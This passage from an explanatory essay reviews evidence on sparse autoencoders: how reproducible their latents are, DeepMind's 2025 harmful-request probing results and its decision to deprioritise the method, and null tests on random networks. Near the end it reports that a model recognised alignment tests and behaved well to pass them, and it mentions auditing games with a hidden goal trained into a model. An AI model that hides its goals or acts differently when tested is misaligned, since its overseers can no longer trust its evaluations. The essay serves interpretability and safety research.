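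In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained one with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were "stable", with matches in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were "unstable", with matches in at most 5%. The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the test is easier because it ignores the encoder. The dictionaries were also half the size and came from a different model.

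Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The labels of unstable latents were also much more often about fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the labels of stable latents.

The unstable latents aren't pure noise, though, because the region of activation space they covered reappeared across runs even when the individual latents rarely did. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that several concepts share a low-dimensional region, and that each run divides it differently. SAEs did this in a synthetic test with planted features, but the researchers don't claim that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

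Some types of SAE are much more repeatable than others. These are the results on GPT-2 for types with about 60 active latents per token:

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

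In this table, SAEs that reconstruct more of the activity are less repeatable. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by pooling latents from several runs and starting a new SAE from the ones that recurred most. After brief further training, it reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Training a single SAE for longer helps only up to a point, as the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

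These results refute the strong form of the fourth assumption, that one training run recovers the model's set of concepts. When two runs give different answers, at most one of them can have found that set, if it exists at all. A weaker form survives, because about half the latents in the GPT-2 study reappeared in almost every run. These latents also seem to reflect something the model learned, since the stable share collapsed when the researchers repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights.

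Getting the same dictionary on every run doesn't prove it is correct either. The runs all use the same loss, so they could all produce the same wrong dictionary, such as one with nine latents for coloured shapes.

### Concepts that are not single directions

Linear probes have found many properties that a single direction captures well, such as a word's first letter. Leask and colleagues cite other probes that predict geographical and temporal information from activations. These results support the second assumption for many concepts, though not for all.

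The best-known exception is the days of the week. According to Leask and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found a cluster of GPT-2 SAE latents whose combined reconstructions for weekday names form a cycle. A cycle is awkward for an SAE because telling the days apart takes two coordinates, and neither coordinate represents a single day. For example, if the seven days were spaced evenly around a circle, about 51 degrees apart, Monday could be at (1, 0) and Tuesday at about (0.62, 0.78).

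An SAE can deal with this circle in at least two ways. It can learn one latent for each day, which activates one latent per token, or it can learn latents along the axes of the plane, which usually activates two. The sparsity penalty prefers one latent per day, and a labeller would be happy with it too, since "Tuesday" is an excellent label. But the dictionary would then be a flat list of seven items, with nothing in it to indicate that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. If the model works out "two days after Monday" by moving around the circle, the labels leave out the part that does the work. (The positions here are invented, and real activations would be messier.)

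The circle lies in a plane, so it refutes only the claim that every concept is a single direction. It is compatible with the looser claim that concepts occupy small linear subspaces. Other researchers go further and treat some concepts as manifolds, meaning curved surfaces along which a quantity varies continuously. A manifold has no natural dividing points, so an SAE can cover it with many narrow latents or a few broad ones. Gerasimov and colleagues cite 2026 work by Bhalla and colleagues arguing that such concepts allow several equally valid sets of latents. On that account, we should expect SAEs trained with different seeds to learn different latents.

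How much of a model looks like this is an open question. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe SAEs designed for subspaces, hierarchies and changes over the course of a text. They treat each design as a different guess about what the units are, and one that the other designs can't be used to check.

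### Whether the concepts are sparse

The third assumption has the least direct evidence, since an SAE is sparse by construction. A few dozen latents can reconstruct an activation fairly well, which shows that a sparse description exists. But the model's own description may not be sparse, and even if it is, it may not be the sparsest one.

Sparsity is plausible because most concepts are irrelevant to most text, and superposition depends on features being rare. But even if each concept occurs rarely, minimising the number of active latents can favour the wrong dictionary, as it does in the blue squares example, where both dictionaries are sparse but the sparser one is wrong.

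Gerasimov and colleagues tried values of K from 32 to 80 in TopK SAEs, and no value stood out as the right number of active latents. As K increased, the variance explained rose from 86% to 90%, the stable share fell from 62% to 50%, and the unstable share more than doubled. The right number may well vary from token to token. These results neither confirm nor refute the third assumption.

### Whether a phrase can name a latent

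Latents with sensible names are easy to find. Grindrod randomly sampled 25 from Gemma Scope, and their labels include references to salt, roofing materials, sports injuries, and aviation regulations and pilot credentials. The difficulty is telling whether a label is accurate and covers what the latent does.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examined latents without using labels or activating text. They multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the model's output weights to find the words it makes more likely. A latent passed as "semantic" if its top ten words were spelled alike, had similar meanings for the model, and stood out from the rest of the vocabulary. In Gemma 2 2B, 24% of latents passed, and in Gemma 2 9B, 26% did. One latent that passed makes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "refrigeration" more likely.

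The figure of a quarter depends heavily on where the researchers set the thresholds. They set each one at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so half the latents at that layer pass each test. If the three tests were independent, 12.5% would pass all three, and if they always agreed, 50% would. A figure of about 25% therefore reflects how the tests overlap more than how many latents have a meaning.

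Liu and Deng switched off passing latents on texts that strongly activated them. In 88% to 100% of pairs, this changed the score of the latent's top word more than switching off a matched latent that had failed. So some latents clearly affect particular words. The ones that failed may have a meaning that doesn't show up in single words, or a function with no natural name, such as directing the model's attention from one token to another.

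Lamsiyah and colleagues also point out that one description can fit several unrelated latents. A phrase like "legal or formal contexts" may be true of a latent without distinguishing it from its neighbours. The evidence for the fifth assumption is therefore mixed. Many latents have a phrase that fits, but nobody has established how many have one that fits only them and describes what they do.

### What the defenders can point to

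SAEs find readable latents in large models, and researchers can use them to change a model's behavior. When Templeton and colleagues strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge latent inside Claude 3 Sonnet, the model turned nearly every conversation to the bridge and eventually identified itself as the bridge. This suggests that the latent has some connection to how the model represents the bridge. Grindrod cautions that steering usually pushes a latent well beyond its normal strength and often reduces the model's output to nonsense.

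Steering also depends on which latents researchers choose. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, distinguish latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that have a recognisable effect on the output. Steering improved considerably when they picked the second kind. This suggests that some earlier disappointing results came from poor selection rather than bad dictionaries.

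SAEs still don't always outperform simpler methods. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a benchmark of interventions meant to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. A direction computed by subtracting average activations scored 84.5, while the same method applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. SAEs were available for only some layers, so the two interventions were applied at different places in the model, and the gap can't be attributed entirely to the SAE.

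Even successful steering doesn't prove that the model uses a concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a small example based on work by Makelov and colleagues. Each activation has three numbers, and the model's output is the sum of the second and third. Input A gives (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the difference comes entirely from the third number. Copying the part of A that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B changes B to (1, 1, 0) and raises its output to 1, the same as A's. The intervention appears to succeed completely, but it works through the second number, which is zero for both inputs without the intervention.

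Defenders also argue that SAEs are improving. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, seem to have reduced absorption. They divide their latents into, say, five groups and learn to reconstruct the activation from the first group alone, then from the first two, and so on. Latents in the first group are used in all five reconstructions, which pushes them to be general. According to Grindrod, this also counteracts the merging of concepts such as blue and square.

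A sample of 25 Matryoshka latents in Grindrod's paper suggests that the hierarchy is still rough. The most general group includes latents for forms of the verb "to be", as expected, but also one for error handling in just-in-time compilation. The most specific group includes one for the word "the". Some of these labels were generated automatically and may be wrong. Still, Matryoshka SAEs improve on 2023 SAEs enough to show that not every defect of the older ones is a defect of the method.

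### The weaker claim

Given this evidence, many researchers now make weaker claims about SAEs. Paulo and Belrose think a dictionary is best viewed as "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not as a complete list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* suggests that SAEs may partly just cluster the data points, which can also be read as a weaker claim, although it was meant as a criticism.

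An SAE is closer to tagging than to ordinary clustering, since it puts each token in dozens of groups instead of one. The comparison with clustering still helps, because people who cluster data know that the result depends on the starting point and the number of clusters, and they find it useful anyway. A supermarket, for example, can sort its customers into eight groups without believing that there are eight kinds of people.

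Most of the criticisms in this section don't apply to the weaker claim that a dictionary is one useful way among many to sort activations. That claim can hold even if another seed or size gives a different dictionary, "Einstein" can be split further, and the days of the week really form a circle. Grindrod's paper columns don't undermine it either, since it doesn't require the latents to be the basic parts of meaning.

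| Assumption | Where it stands | Does the weaker claim need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A definite set of concepts | Open; SAEs have not found one | No |
| Each concept is one direction | False for some concepts, well supported for others | No |
| Few concepts per token | Open | No, only that few latents are active, which training ensures |
| The loss recovers the concepts | Refuted for a single training run; about half the latents recur in the best-studied case | No |
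| A phrase can name each one | Open; true of many latents, at least loosely | Yes, for enough latents to be useful |

Paulo and Belrose recall that some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and then verify, for example, that it will never lie. A dictionary can't support that kind of conclusion if it leaves out readable latents that another seed would have found. It can show that a feature is present but not that one is absent. Without further tests, it also can't explain how the model reached an answer, because a useful way of sorting activations may not match the steps of the computation.

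Lamsiyah and colleagues reach a similar position from the wider literature. They separate four questions: whether an SAE recovers a known structure, whether its descriptions predict anything, whether it captures the model's own computation, and whether it helps with a task. A good answer to one doesn't settle the others. They also propose an experiment that would help with the dispute over seeds: match latents across runs and check whether the matched ones have the same effect when someone intervenes on them. If they do, it would be much more plausible that the model uses the recurring latents.

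The first premise therefore holds against anyone who reads a dictionary as a list of the model's concepts, and "disputed" understates the problems with the fourth assumption. The premise has much less force against the weaker claim. Defenders of that claim can accept almost every result above, but they have to show that SAEs sort activations more usefully than methods that need less compute. For a concept that someone can already name, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a linear probe. They think an SAE makes more sense when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for, or want one set of latents for many different questions.

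## Google DeepMind's 2025 decision to deprioritise the method

In early 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, found that SAEs performed worse on a practical task than methods that need less compute. In March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in an informal post and announced that the team was deprioritising fundamental SAE research. The decision got a lot of attention because few groups had put more work into the method.

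### Why the team wanted a practical test

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. Smith and colleagues thought that latents showed far more structure than chance would produce. But when they typed an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, the latents that activated often had no clear explanation. The team doubted that anyone could fix all the known flaws and wasn't sure that a true set of concepts exists.

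A flawed tool could still be useful if it helped researchers find out, for example, whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals. The team reasoned that if SAEs were becoming good enough for that, they should already make possible something that is hard to do without them. It therefore looked for a downstream task, meaning one that a person can describe without mentioning interpretability, and compared SAEs with well-implemented simpler methods (baselines). The SAE didn't have to win, since coming close with a different approach would also have been encouraging.

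The team chose to detect harmful requests, especially requests unlike those in the training data. It expected SAEs to have an advantage on this task. A linear probe can use every number in the activation vector, so it may learn accidental patterns that separate the training examples. A probe limited to a few readable latents is less able to do this and might work better on unfamiliar prompts.

### Detecting harmful requests

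The experiment used Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of a mid-sized Google model, with activations taken from layer 20, where probes worked most reliably. The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks, text designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, to some of the harmful requests. They also put prompts inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in a passage. Asking how many words a dangerous request contains is harmless, so a probe that only detects alarming words will misclassify it.

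The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and kept 1,014 more of the same kind for validation. It then tested them on 3,850 "out-of-distribution" examples, which came from other datasets and included two jailbreaks and two innocent tasks that were not in the training data. The innocent tasks were to repeat the prompt in capital letters and to suggest synonyms for its key words.

The metric was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, only the pair scoring 0.4 and 0.5 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The AUROC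 doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alarm.

The simplest SAE probe used the strength of one latent. The k-sparse probes used k latents, for example the k whose average strength differed most between harmful and harmless training prompts. The last type used the SAE's whole reconstruction of the activation vector.

| Probe | Prompts like the training data | Out-of-distribution prompts |
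|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | About 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Failed to fit even the training set | Below the linear probe, though the best came close in some cases |
| About 20 SAE latents | Near perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 below the activations | 0.048 below the activations |

The team had expected the opposite on out-of-distribution prompts. The linear probe's near-perfect score also surprised the team, which suggested using such probes to monitor deployed models with little compute.

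The researchers considered whether the SAEs' training data had put them at a disadvantage. Gemma Scope's SAEs for chat models were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on real conversations, so they might have missed concepts that matter in chat. The team trained new SAEs on conversations and also fine-tuned the old ones, and both approaches worked about equally well. Fine-tuning closed roughly half the performance gap between the SAEs and the linear probe. Other variations, such as resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning or adding the probe's training prompts, made no significant difference.

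The probe on the reconstruction has access to everything the SAE kept, however many latents that takes, so its lower score means that the SAE discarded some information about harmful intent. If the out-of-distribution loss of 0.048 is a difference in AUROC, this probe would wrongly order about 49 in every thousand pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, compared with about one for the probe on the activations. The loss was tiny on familiar prompts, perhaps because other clues made up for the missing information. Fine-tuning on chat data reduced the out-of-distribution loss only to 0.039.

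Lost information may not be the whole explanation. A dictionary can have latents for accidental patterns in the data as well as the real signal, and sparse probing does not favour the latents for the real signal. As noted earlier, the model may also have no single concept of harmful intent. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these causes contributed.

### The question marks in the training data

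SAEs did help with the experiment itself. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers found that only the harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. A probe could therefore have scored well by detecting question marks. The team also found other formatting differences, such as prompts ending in brackets, and removed them before the final tests.

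The linear probe also benefited from this, because the team trained it on data cleaned with an SAE's help. Smith and colleagues point out that this slightly biases the comparison against SAEs. They weren't sure they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data. However, Kantamneni and colleagues, discussed below, found similar flaws by running a linear probe over a large body of general text and looking at where it was most active. The DeepMind team thought this would probably have worked for them too, given more time.

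An SAE can be used this way even if nobody has trained one for the model under study. Someone who wants to check a dataset before training on it can run the text through Gemma 2 and look at the SAE latents, since the aim is to learn about the text.

### Probing, steering and unlearning

The harmful-intent result was only part of the team's reason for deprioritising SAEs. Smith and colleagues also cited three studies, on other tasks, in which SAEs had mostly failed to beat simpler methods. Two of these studies share authors with the DeepMind post, so they aren't entirely independent of it.

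In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they tried five standard methods and kept the one that did best on validation data. Then they added SAE probes to the options, selected again, and checked whether the test score improved. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test set.

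With plenty of data, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAEs slightly lowered average test performance. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, or mislabelling up to half of the examples. SAEs did not meaningfully improve performance in any of these conditions.

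They also tested what happened when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. One latent picked out English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. Its score fell to 0.64 when the test sentences were translated into French, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. "Mentions of living rooms" would be a reasonable label for this latent, and no English passage would show that the label is too broad. Another latent separated text about Italy from other text almost perfectly, although its automated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". In both cases, a downstream task with known answers exposed a label error.

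Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes at detecting misuse related to biology. Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why their own results differed. They had used each latent's activation on only the last token, while the Anthropic researchers had used its highest activation anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the Anthropic approach on 60 tasks, the share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. Most of this apparent advantage arose because the baselines still read only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once the researchers added a baseline that learned which tokens in the prompt to attend to.

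Newer SAEs performed slightly better at probing across eight types released between October 2023 and December 2024, including Matryoshka SAEs, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Kantamneni and colleagues call their study a single data point and say they don't intend it as "a wholesale critique of the SAE paradigm".

Steering looked more promising, since it had made Claude claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers, and ways of detecting the concept in text. Its concepts came from the automated labels of Gemma Scope latents, 500 for each of four model layers. Every concept therefore had a latent that supposedly stood for it, which ought to have favoured SAEs.

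A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any one of them made it 0. A model steered toward bridges would get no credit for talking only about bridges when the user wanted a recipe.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
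|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt (steering), or asking a model whether it is present (detection) | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 | Not tested |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent that has the concept as its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent that best matches labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
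| Counting words | Not tested | 0.914 |

In the two SAE rows, choosing a latent with labelled examples instead of by its automated label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often had a better latent for the concept than the one with the matching label. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. But the latents chosen with examples steered no better, so the labels can't explain the steering result. Even in detection, these latents did about as well as a classifier that counts words.

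Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They used a supervised pipeline to select and label latents, and got close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. This agrees with the earlier finding that SAEs steer much better when researchers choose latents for their effect on the output. But the result supports a narrower claim for SAEs, because a supervised pipeline loses some of the appeal of a method meant to work without anyone specifying the concept first. LoRA itself also did worse than prompting in the original benchmark.

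The third task was unlearning, or removing knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities intact. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 for the smaller model, Gemma 2B.

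One of that model's latents responds to text about evolution and natural selection. The researchers varied its strength while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect, but forcing it to about −20 made the model switch from the right answer to a wrong one with more than 99% confidence, without lowering its performance on unrelated questions. The intervention worked for 19 of the 24 possible orders of the answer options.

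Scaling up was harder. Farrell and colleagues set between 10 and 50 latents in Gemma 2 2B to negative values whenever they became active, and compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), an existing fine-tuning technique. Both removed a similar amount of knowledge, but the SAE method did more damage on unrelated multiple-choice questions, though it appeared to do less damage to the model's predictions of ordinary web text. They concluded that SAE-based unlearning would need a large change in either the SAEs or the intervention method. Others kept trying, as in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

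### What the team concluded

Smith and colleagues found the shortage of good results more worrying than any single failure. If SAEs were a big step forward, they argued, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines. Most of the successes they knew of were in narrow settings. For example, Karvonen and colleagues had used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for search patterns) in code, and had beaten the baselines when labelled data was scarce. The DeepMind team considered regular expressions a fairly simple concept that an SAE would easily capture. It concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

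The team planned to keep SAEs as a tool and said it might return to the research if someone made progress on the main problems. It was "particularly excited" about using them to investigate mysterious behaviour in models. It did not claim that SAEs are useless, that nobody should work on them, or that linear probes would win on every out-of-distribution task. It also acknowledged that such comparisons are hard to learn from, because a single failure or success may be due to the choice of task.

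The post also includes some SAE research, such as a proposal to weight label scores by how often each latent is active, and a change to the loss that suppresses latents active on a large share of tokens. The next projects the team named were comparing models before and after training, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

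### Whether the result counts against SAEs

Sam Marks copied the discussion that followed on X into the post's comments. In it, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, said people had originally hoped SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply, and break activations down completely. He still considered the first promising. The team had tested the other two, and he thought a crisp and complete breakdown should have done better at detecting harmful requests.

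Marks disagreed that sparse probing tests either of those properties. He thought it tests whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false even if the SAE were perfect. Suppose that what people call harmful depends on forty separate considerations, and that a perfect dictionary has one latent for each. A probe limited to twenty latents would miss half of them, while a linear probe on the activations could use all forty. Marks thought the negative result was valuable, but that it showed a limitation of interpretability in general, in a setting where he had seen little reason to expect interpretability to help.

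Nanda replied that the evidence as a whole had changed his mind. He would have been content if SAEs had come close to the linear probes, but the clear gap suggested that SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. People want to detect harmful intent, he argued, and SAEs were worse at it than probes, whether because the model lacked the concept or because the SAE had learned it badly.

Marks's objection is strong against the probes that used one latent or twenty, but it doesn't apply to the probe on the reconstruction, which had no limit on the number of latents. If an SAE reconstructed activations perfectly, that probe would do exactly as well as one on the activations themselves. The loss of 0.048 therefore reflects a defect in these SAEs. This doesn't show whether the defect is a dictionary error that better training would remove. Fine-tuning removed less than a fifth of the loss.

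A commenter on the post argued that the model's own concept of harmful intent, which the commenter called "schmarmful" intent, may differ slightly from the one people used to label the prompts. In that case, an SAE that captured the model's concept exactly would lose to a linear probe trained on the human one. The commenter suggested that predicting what the model does next, such as whether it refuses, would be a better test. This matters for the claim that latents match features, because the harmful-intent experiment scored probes only against human categories.

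Marks argued that poor reconstruction and vague latents count against SAEs specifically, whereas an ordinary method matching SAEs on some task also suggests that interpretability as a whole is needed less often than people thought. He counted linear probes as ordinary methods if nobody examines the direction they learn. Arthur Conmy, a member of the DeepMind team, largely agreed and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly.

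Marks did accept one form of the experiment as fair, in which a person uses their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using OpenAI's o1 model instead of a person to judge the latents' labels. From probes that used eight latents, they kept only the latent whose label o1 rated most relevant. On two tasks, this raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it.

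### Pragmatic interpretability and Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider change in the team's direction. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now chose problems that seemed important for making advanced AI safe. Researchers would judge their progress by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on current models that stand in for the real goal. They would try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, linear probes and reading a model's written reasoning.

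The team used its own SAE work as a cautionary example. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, largely improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. In hindsight, it didn't know how a lower but still imperfect error related to usefulness. It felt it had learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable, and much more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests. This supports the third premise of the argument about automation, though the evidence here concerns reconstruction scores rather than labels. Better scores on the method's own measures gave these researchers little evidence about its assumptions.

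The team acknowledges that proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by recognising only sentences in which a model openly decides to lie, and miss real deception. Other researchers still favour the ambitious goal of fully understanding networks from the bottom up. The post *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes an ongoing debate between this approach and the pragmatic one, and argues that both sides are missing something.

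Later the same month, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a much larger collection of SAEs than the first. The team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs but hoped the release would be useful to others. In the technical paper, McDougall and colleagues attribute the timing to a surge of work using SAEs to study complicated, multi-step behaviour. The company's own announcement was more enthusiastic, describing the release as a microscope that lets researchers see what models are "thinking about".

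The release included several of the fixes discussed in March. Every SAE for a base model has a version fine-tuned for the chat model. The training used a Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption and a penalty that stopped latents from being active too often. The collection has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents for each layer, and a wider range of sizes for four layers of each model. It also contains transcoders, which are related to SAEs but learn to imitate what one part of a network does to its input, so researchers can trace a computation through several steps.

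Publishing more SAEs while doing less research on whether they work is consistent if others find the tool useful. But the release gave people many more latents to label while its makers still had doubts about the method.

### Where SAEs have been useful

The team's later view is that SAEs are good at finding things nobody was looking for, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it. In one of its main examples, SAEs revealed latents that seem to respond according to whether the model knows facts about a person or thing. Changing the strength of these latents could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or claim not to know the answers to simple questions. In another example, SAEs helped researchers discover that models sometimes plan ahead before writing.

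In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a hidden goal into a model, and others who don't know the goal try to uncover it. Because the answer is known, the game directly tests whether a method helps people understand a model. In one such game, SAEs helped extract the hidden goal. Marks, who worked on that game, later said that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline.

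| Use | Result with SAEs | Result with a simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovering a hidden goal | Helped to extract it | Searching the training data by meaning also did well |
| Finding flaws in a dataset | Exposed the question marks | Linear probes found similar flaws in other datasets |
| Removing a classifier's reliance on gender | Worked without examples that isolated gender | Deleting gendered words also did well |
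| Preventing regular expressions in code | Beat the baselines when labelled data was scarce | Did worse |
| Reducing a model's awareness of being tested | Did not beat the simpler method | A direction from one pair of prompts worked best |

SAEs can outperform linear probes when a dataset contains errors. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent that responds to ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and the majority disagreed with the labels on 25% of them. On the disputed sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than a linear probe trained on the same faulty labels, although both methods had revealed the errors.

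Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable in settings where nobody has data that separates the behaviour they want from the behaviour they don't, rather than for discovery. The gender experiment was meant to be an example. A classifier had learned to use gender, and the researchers removed the gender-related latents without needing any examples that isolated gender. Since deleting gendered words also worked well, Marks conceded that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still found the general argument sound. A respondent doubted that the situation would often arise in practice, because people willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could collect better data instead.

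Awareness of being tested may be a real case where working with a model's internals is useful, as Marks would predict. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Google DeepMind thinks it is very hard to write test scenarios realistic enough to solve this in the long run. Anthropic's researchers instead subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. However, the direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts rather than from a sparse autoencoder.

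## Whether label scores can show that the method is failing

Google DeepMind's team learned little from better reconstruction scores about whether SAEs work. The argument's second premise is that label scores, similarly, stay high even when the assumptions behind SAEs fail. Researchers can check this by running the method on cases where they know something is missing or broken and seeing whether the scores fall.

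### The logic of a null test

A null test runs a method where there is nothing for it to find. If a metal detector beeps as often over clean sand as over a beach, the beeping is not evidence of coins on the beach, though there may still be some. Researchers had already used such tests on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that a network supposedly relied on.

A high label score is strong evidence that a latent came from a trained network only if latents from a network with random weights rarely score as high. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 85 of every 100 latents in an SAE for a trained network score above 0.8. A researcher tosses a coin to choose between that SAE and one for a network with random weights, then draws a latent at random, and it scores above 0.8. If only 10 of every 100 latents from the random network score that high, the chance that this one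 came from the trained network is 85/95, or 89%. If 80 of every 100 do, the chance is 85/165, or about 52%, which is barely above the 50% chance before the score was known.

A language model can have "nothing to find" in at least two senses. It may have random weights, so it has learned nothing but still receives ordinary English, or it may receive noise in place of words, so it has no language to work on. Testing these two cases can give different results.

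### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran both tests on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model, which differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the network:

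| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Random | Learned |
| Randomised throughout | Random | Random, but always the same for a given token |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own starting weights, before any training | Same as the weights |
| Control | Learned | New noise each time a token appears |

When the researchers randomised a matrix, they drew the new values from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the old ones. They then trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per token on several layers of each version, using 100 million tokens of text. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, and Llama 3.1 70B labelled and scored them. The researchers mainly used fuzzing scores, reported as an AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

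In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Detection scores showed a similar pattern, and the trained and random networks were also closer to each other than to the control on the usual reconstruction measures. The pattern held when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text, and when they varied the dictionary size and the number of active latents on a smaller model.

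They also tried a deliberately poor SAE on the one-billion-parameter model, with a dictionary only twice as wide as the activation vector and four active latents per token. Its reconstructions were clearly worse than those of the standard SAEs, but its label scores were about the same, so the scores did not reveal the dictionary error. Label scores were more informative for SAEs trained on only a million tokens, where they fell sharply in the later layers.

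The earlier paper *Towards Monosemanticity* reported that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues see no conflict with their results, because in their tests the random versions of small models scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. The dictionaries also grew, since each had 64 latents for every dimension of the activation vector. Heap and colleagues suspect that latents in bigger dictionaries are more specific and therefore easier to label. If so, label scores become less useful for detecting an untrained network as SAEs approach the sizes that researchers want to use.

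The other contrary result comes from chess, where Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a network trained on chess games than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that sparsity lines up with meaning in text because a rare word is also a rare concept, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. Chess also differs from language in that the board positions are known, so researchers can check latents against facts. The chess result is therefore better evidence that SAEs learn something from trained networks than it is that label scores would reveal a failure to do so.

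### Latents for single words

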